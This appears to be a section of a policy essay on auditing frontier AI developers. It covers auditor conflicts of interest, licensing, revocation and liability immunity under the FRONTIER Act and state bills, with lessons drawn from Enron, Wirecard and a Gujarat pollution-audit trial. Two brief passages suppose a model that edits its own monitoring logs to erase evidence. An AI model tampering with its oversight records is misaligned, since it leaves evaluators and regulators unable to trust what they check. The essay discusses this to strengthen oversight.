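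### What a ban on results-based fees leaves out

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The auditor only has to disclose its staff's other conflicts of interest in its report, so an engineer who left the developer last year could audit her old colleagues as long as the report mentioned it. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules on payment and financial interests for its compliance audits. It has no equivalent clause for IVOs, whose judgements matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

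Banning results-based fees prevents crude bribery, but an auditor still wants its contract renewed. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to switch to a rival IVO, the IVO loses an average of $10 million in fees by writing it. This incentive exists even if the contract doesn't mention it. X's change of auditor after its first audit under the Digital Services Act shows that the worry is realistic.

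King expects competition to keep IVOs rigorous, because no developer wants an evaluator that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer could still prefer an evaluator that is fast, competent, inexpensive and lenient. Some developers might pay for a strict one to impress customers or insurers. For the others, King's argument depends on his further point that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work is biased or shoddy.

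### Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen stood to lose more than the audit fee if it disputed Enron's accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, though companies still pay for their own audits. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

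The main failure in EY's audits of Wirecard, a German payments company, was the evidence EY accepted. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

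An AI evaluator could make EY's mistake even with no wish to please its client. If it asks the developer for a copy of the monitoring logs, it sees only what they contain now, and a model that can edit them may already have removed the evidence. The evaluator needs a record that neither the model nor the developer could have changed, and rules on independence would not make it ask for one.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

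Besides the inspections described earlier, Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor. The auditor visits during the year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can strike off auditors for false reporting. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a new system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one.

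| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | Fixed in advance, and enough to cover a proper audit |
| Re-checks | Not a regular part of the system | Technicians re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year for readings that matched the re-checks |

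The researchers also had technicians take their own measurements at factories under the usual system, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the true levels were often well above it. As a result, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the particulate limit, when 59% did.

Auditors in the trial system were 80% less likely to report that a factory was within the limit when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more honest in the trial system, so better recruitment alone doesn't explain the difference.

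Average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. The inspection trial produced no such fall, probably because random visits found few of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish. An honest audit of every factory in the group would expose all of these polluters. Accurate reports seem to have made the worst polluters more afraid of the regulator's existing powers.

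The trial changed everything in the table together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checking had the most effect. Chimney readings are also easy to re-check, because two honest technicians should get roughly the same number. Few AI evaluators would invent a result, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. They would be more likely to test fewer things, describe a fault mildly or give the developer the benefit of the doubt, and a second evaluator would have trouble proving that any of these was wrong.

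### Could AI evaluators work under the same system?

A lottery among three or four IVOs would achieve less than one among dozens of audit firms, and it might assign a cybersecurity specialist to a developer whose main risk was biological. But the most important change would be to stop developers from choosing and dismissing their evaluators. The government could appoint each IVO for a fixed term and pay it from a levy on very large developers. Choosing at random from qualified candidates would also protect developers from a Secretary of Commerce who wanted to assign them a hostile evaluator.

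Congress would probably have to amend the FRONTIER Act to allow this, because the bill has each developer retain its own IVO. Until then, the Under Secretary might achieve part of the same result through her conflict-of-interest rules. She could set a minimum contract length, for example, or require a developer to explain to her why it wanted to dismiss an IVO.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several measures, including standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before anyone can move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

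AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would replace the arrangement with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would have a better reason than an auditor to be strict. This might work well for accidents that cost millions. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, and no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so insurers would have much less reason to care about the worst outcomes. They would still need somebody to test the model, and they might not tell the government what they learned.

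### Who needs a licence?

Licensing lets a government reject bad evaluators before they start and remove them later. AISMA requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but sets up no licensing system, so Illinois will do neither, and in practice the developer decides who is competent.

The White House Accord has even fewer requirements for the auditors that six companies are due to hire by the end of December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out in November that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a developer's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion on them, and two companies could both keep their promise even if their audits differed greatly in quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from strict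 entry requirements, but she is right about the gap. She also makes the less self-interested point that understanding how models behave and auditing a company take different skills, so people with one of those skills are not automatically qualified to do the whole job.

Under New York's pending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026), developers could hire any verifier without a mutual financial stake until the end of 2028. From January 2029, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state's AI office. Before accrediting a verifier, the office would have to confirm that the verifier had experts in corporate compliance and in the safety of frontier models, and that it could deal with conflicts of interest. The office would also write the rules for withdrawing accreditation, and it could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave. That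 would discourage assessors from being lenient toward companies they hope to join, but the bill does not mention people moving from developers to verifiers.

An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The state dropped both rules. According to CalMatters, the final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apparently ask for one as soon as it ends. The law keeps a broader ban on audits by anyone with an interest likely to impair their independence, which might cover the company's recent employees. It also forbids auditors to retaliate against their own staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its place on the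 state register, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

California's separate designation system for IVOs will be optional for developers, so a developer that dislikes the designated IVOs can use another auditor or none. The text of SB 813 from GovBuddy lists what the state must consider before suspending or ending a designation: poor adherence to standards, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and misrepresentations in its application or audit reports. But the state will not normally receive the audit reports, so it may depend on a whistleblower or an unhappy client to find out that one was false, and clients rarely complain about a report that was too favourable.

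The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the most demanding entry requirements. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it would check repairs and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate "to ensure" that the models it assessed met the safety standard. No plan could satisfy a strict reading of that requirement, because the developer is free to ignore the IVO's advice.

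The bill's restrictions on state audit rules would probably also block New York's accreditation system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the federal market for evaluators would take years to set up, while the restrictions on states would apply immediately. During those years, a developer's compliance auditor might not need a licence from anyone.

### When an IVO must lose its licence

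The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if she found that it had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or failed in its other duties. These grounds concern how the IVO works. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make.

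Fathom (2026) praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This has an advantage over checking procedures, because an IVO could follow every step of its plan and still miss the fault that mattered. It also gives an IVO a reason to put bad news in writing, since a written warning could save its business. Without such a rule, an IVO that noticed the editable logs might mention them by telephone but leave them out of its report to keep the client happy.

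The rule encourages an IVO to recommend too much mainly when the recommendations cost it little. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million, and one more routine recommendation costs $5,000 in staff time and mild irritation for the client. Considering only money, the IVO should add the recommendation if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will later save the licence. But if the IVO advises the developer to postpone a launch, the annoyed client might take away $10 million of business, so the IVO gains only if the chance that the advice will save the licence is above 20%. It would therefore give too many warnings about minor matters and too few about those that would cost the developer most.

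The bill partly discourages IVOs from padding their reports with unnecessary recommendations. Recommendations are supposed to be corrective actions *necessary* to meet the safety standard, and the lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate. An IVO that listed 40 necessary repairs would be certifying that the model would fail the standard unless every one was made, which the developer would dispute. The Under Secretary could discourage padding further by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and estimate how much each would reduce the risk. After an accident, she could then give an IVO little credit for recommending the right repair if it had ranked that repair near the bottom of a long list.

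The rule could also punish an IVO for correcting its own mistake. Suppose it approves a developer's safeguards in January and discovers in March that the model had been able to edit its logs all along. It files a supplemental report at once, and the developer fixes the fault within a week. The model failed the standard from January to March, but the developer had not ignored any advice. The exception, read literally, does not apply, so the IVO must lose its licence. An IVO that feared this might say nothing, or claim that the fault appeared only after its January report. The Under Secretary would probably find a way to avoid such a harsh result, but the bill should explicitly protect prompt corrections.

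She would also have to decide whether a model had really failed the standard. An IVO might sensibly accept a small risk in return for large benefits and be unlucky, but after a disaster few people would agree that the decision had been reasonable. And because catastrophes are rare, a careless IVO could approve weak safeguards for ten years without anything going wrong. A rule based on results therefore works poorly unless somebody looks for failures before they cause harm.

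Revocation is also a blunt penalty. The bill would let the Under Secretary form panels of experts to advise her on granting and revoking licences, and its clause on corrective action might let her require improvements before revoking one. But it gives her no power to fine IVOs, which matters because she may hesitate to close one of only a few.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from liability. A victim would have to show, among other things, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.

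The procedure would make this even harder. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had considered any early request to dismiss the case. An IVO that had complied with its obligations under the bill could not be guilty of willful misconduct. If the catastrophe destroyed property without injuring anybody, nobody could sue the IVO, even if it had lied. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions none of this.

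There is a serious case for giving evaluators some protection from lawsuits. An evaluator with revenue of $20 million could not survive a lawsuit over a $10 billion disaster, even one it would eventually win. Insurers might refuse to cover it or charge more than it earns in fees. Competent people would then stay out of the business, and very large developers would have no IVO to hire. Evaluators who feared lawsuits might also fill their reports with legal disclaimers, making the reports less useful to officials. Victims could still sue the developer, which has far more money and decided to run the model.

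But the immunity goes much further than this argument justifies. Lawsuits compensate people and give professionals a reason to be careful when no regulator is watching. The bill would remove that reason by shielding IVOs from liability for ordinary carelessness and even gross negligence. Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, called limits on liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. They were discussing a California policy report, not IVOs, but the same uncertainty applies here. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an IVO would need only to have held a licence at the time of the assessment.

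Oddly, the protection also covers only losses from a catastrophic risk. An IVO whose careless work contributed to an accident that injured 400 people would be immune, but it might still face an ordinary negligence claim if the accident injured only 40, too few to count as a catastrophe. It is unclear whether a subcontractor, such as a small biosecurity laboratory, is also immune, because the bill gives subcontractors the IVO's obligations but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs.

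A cap on damages would be a better compromise. A $20 million judgment would be enough to wipe out a firm worth $20 million, so the threat of a $10 billion judgment would do little more to discipline it. Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to, say, five times their annual fee from the developer, require them to insure for that amount, and remove the cap for deliberate misconduct. Insurers would then have a reason to examine an IVO's methods before covering it. Germany caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence, and after the Wirecard accounting scandal it raised the limit for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million.

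### Who would check the IVO's work?

The certificate that an IVO's lead assessor signs would also cover the IVO's qualifications, its freedom from conflicts of interest and its compliance with the regulations. The bill's fines for misrepresentation apply only to developers, so it would not fine the IVO if the assessor lied. The assessor could still be prosecuted under a separate federal law that makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. That law would not apply to an assessor who honestly believed a bad report.

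Somebody has to repeat an evaluator's work to catch honest mistakes. When the Under Secretary orders an extra assessment, the FRONTIER Act lets her require it from "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one that did the original work. This is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's re-checks. If she had a different IVO repeat a few randomly chosen tests each year, no IVO could know in advance which of its tests a rival would repeat.

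An evaluator asked to judge a rival might exaggerate the rival's errors to win its client, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment later. A government laboratory would have neither motive. King notes that the June draft of the legislation gave CAISI a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it, but the July bill includes neither the role nor the funding. The Under Secretary would therefore have to find the engineers elsewhere.

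The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would monitor the market as a whole. Its first report to Congress would be due within a year of enactment, possibly before any IVO had finished an assessment. GAO would count the IVOs each year and assess how independent they were, whether they could meet demand, and what kept new ones out of the market. For example, it could warn Congress that one developer provided 80% of an IVO's income and recommend a change in the law. The bill does not require GAO to judge whether any particular assessment was right.

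Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But these were licensed firms in a profession more than a century old, with detailed standards and a regulator they knew might inspect them. AI evaluators have far less experience and few agreed standards, so inspectors would probably find at least as many gaps in their work.
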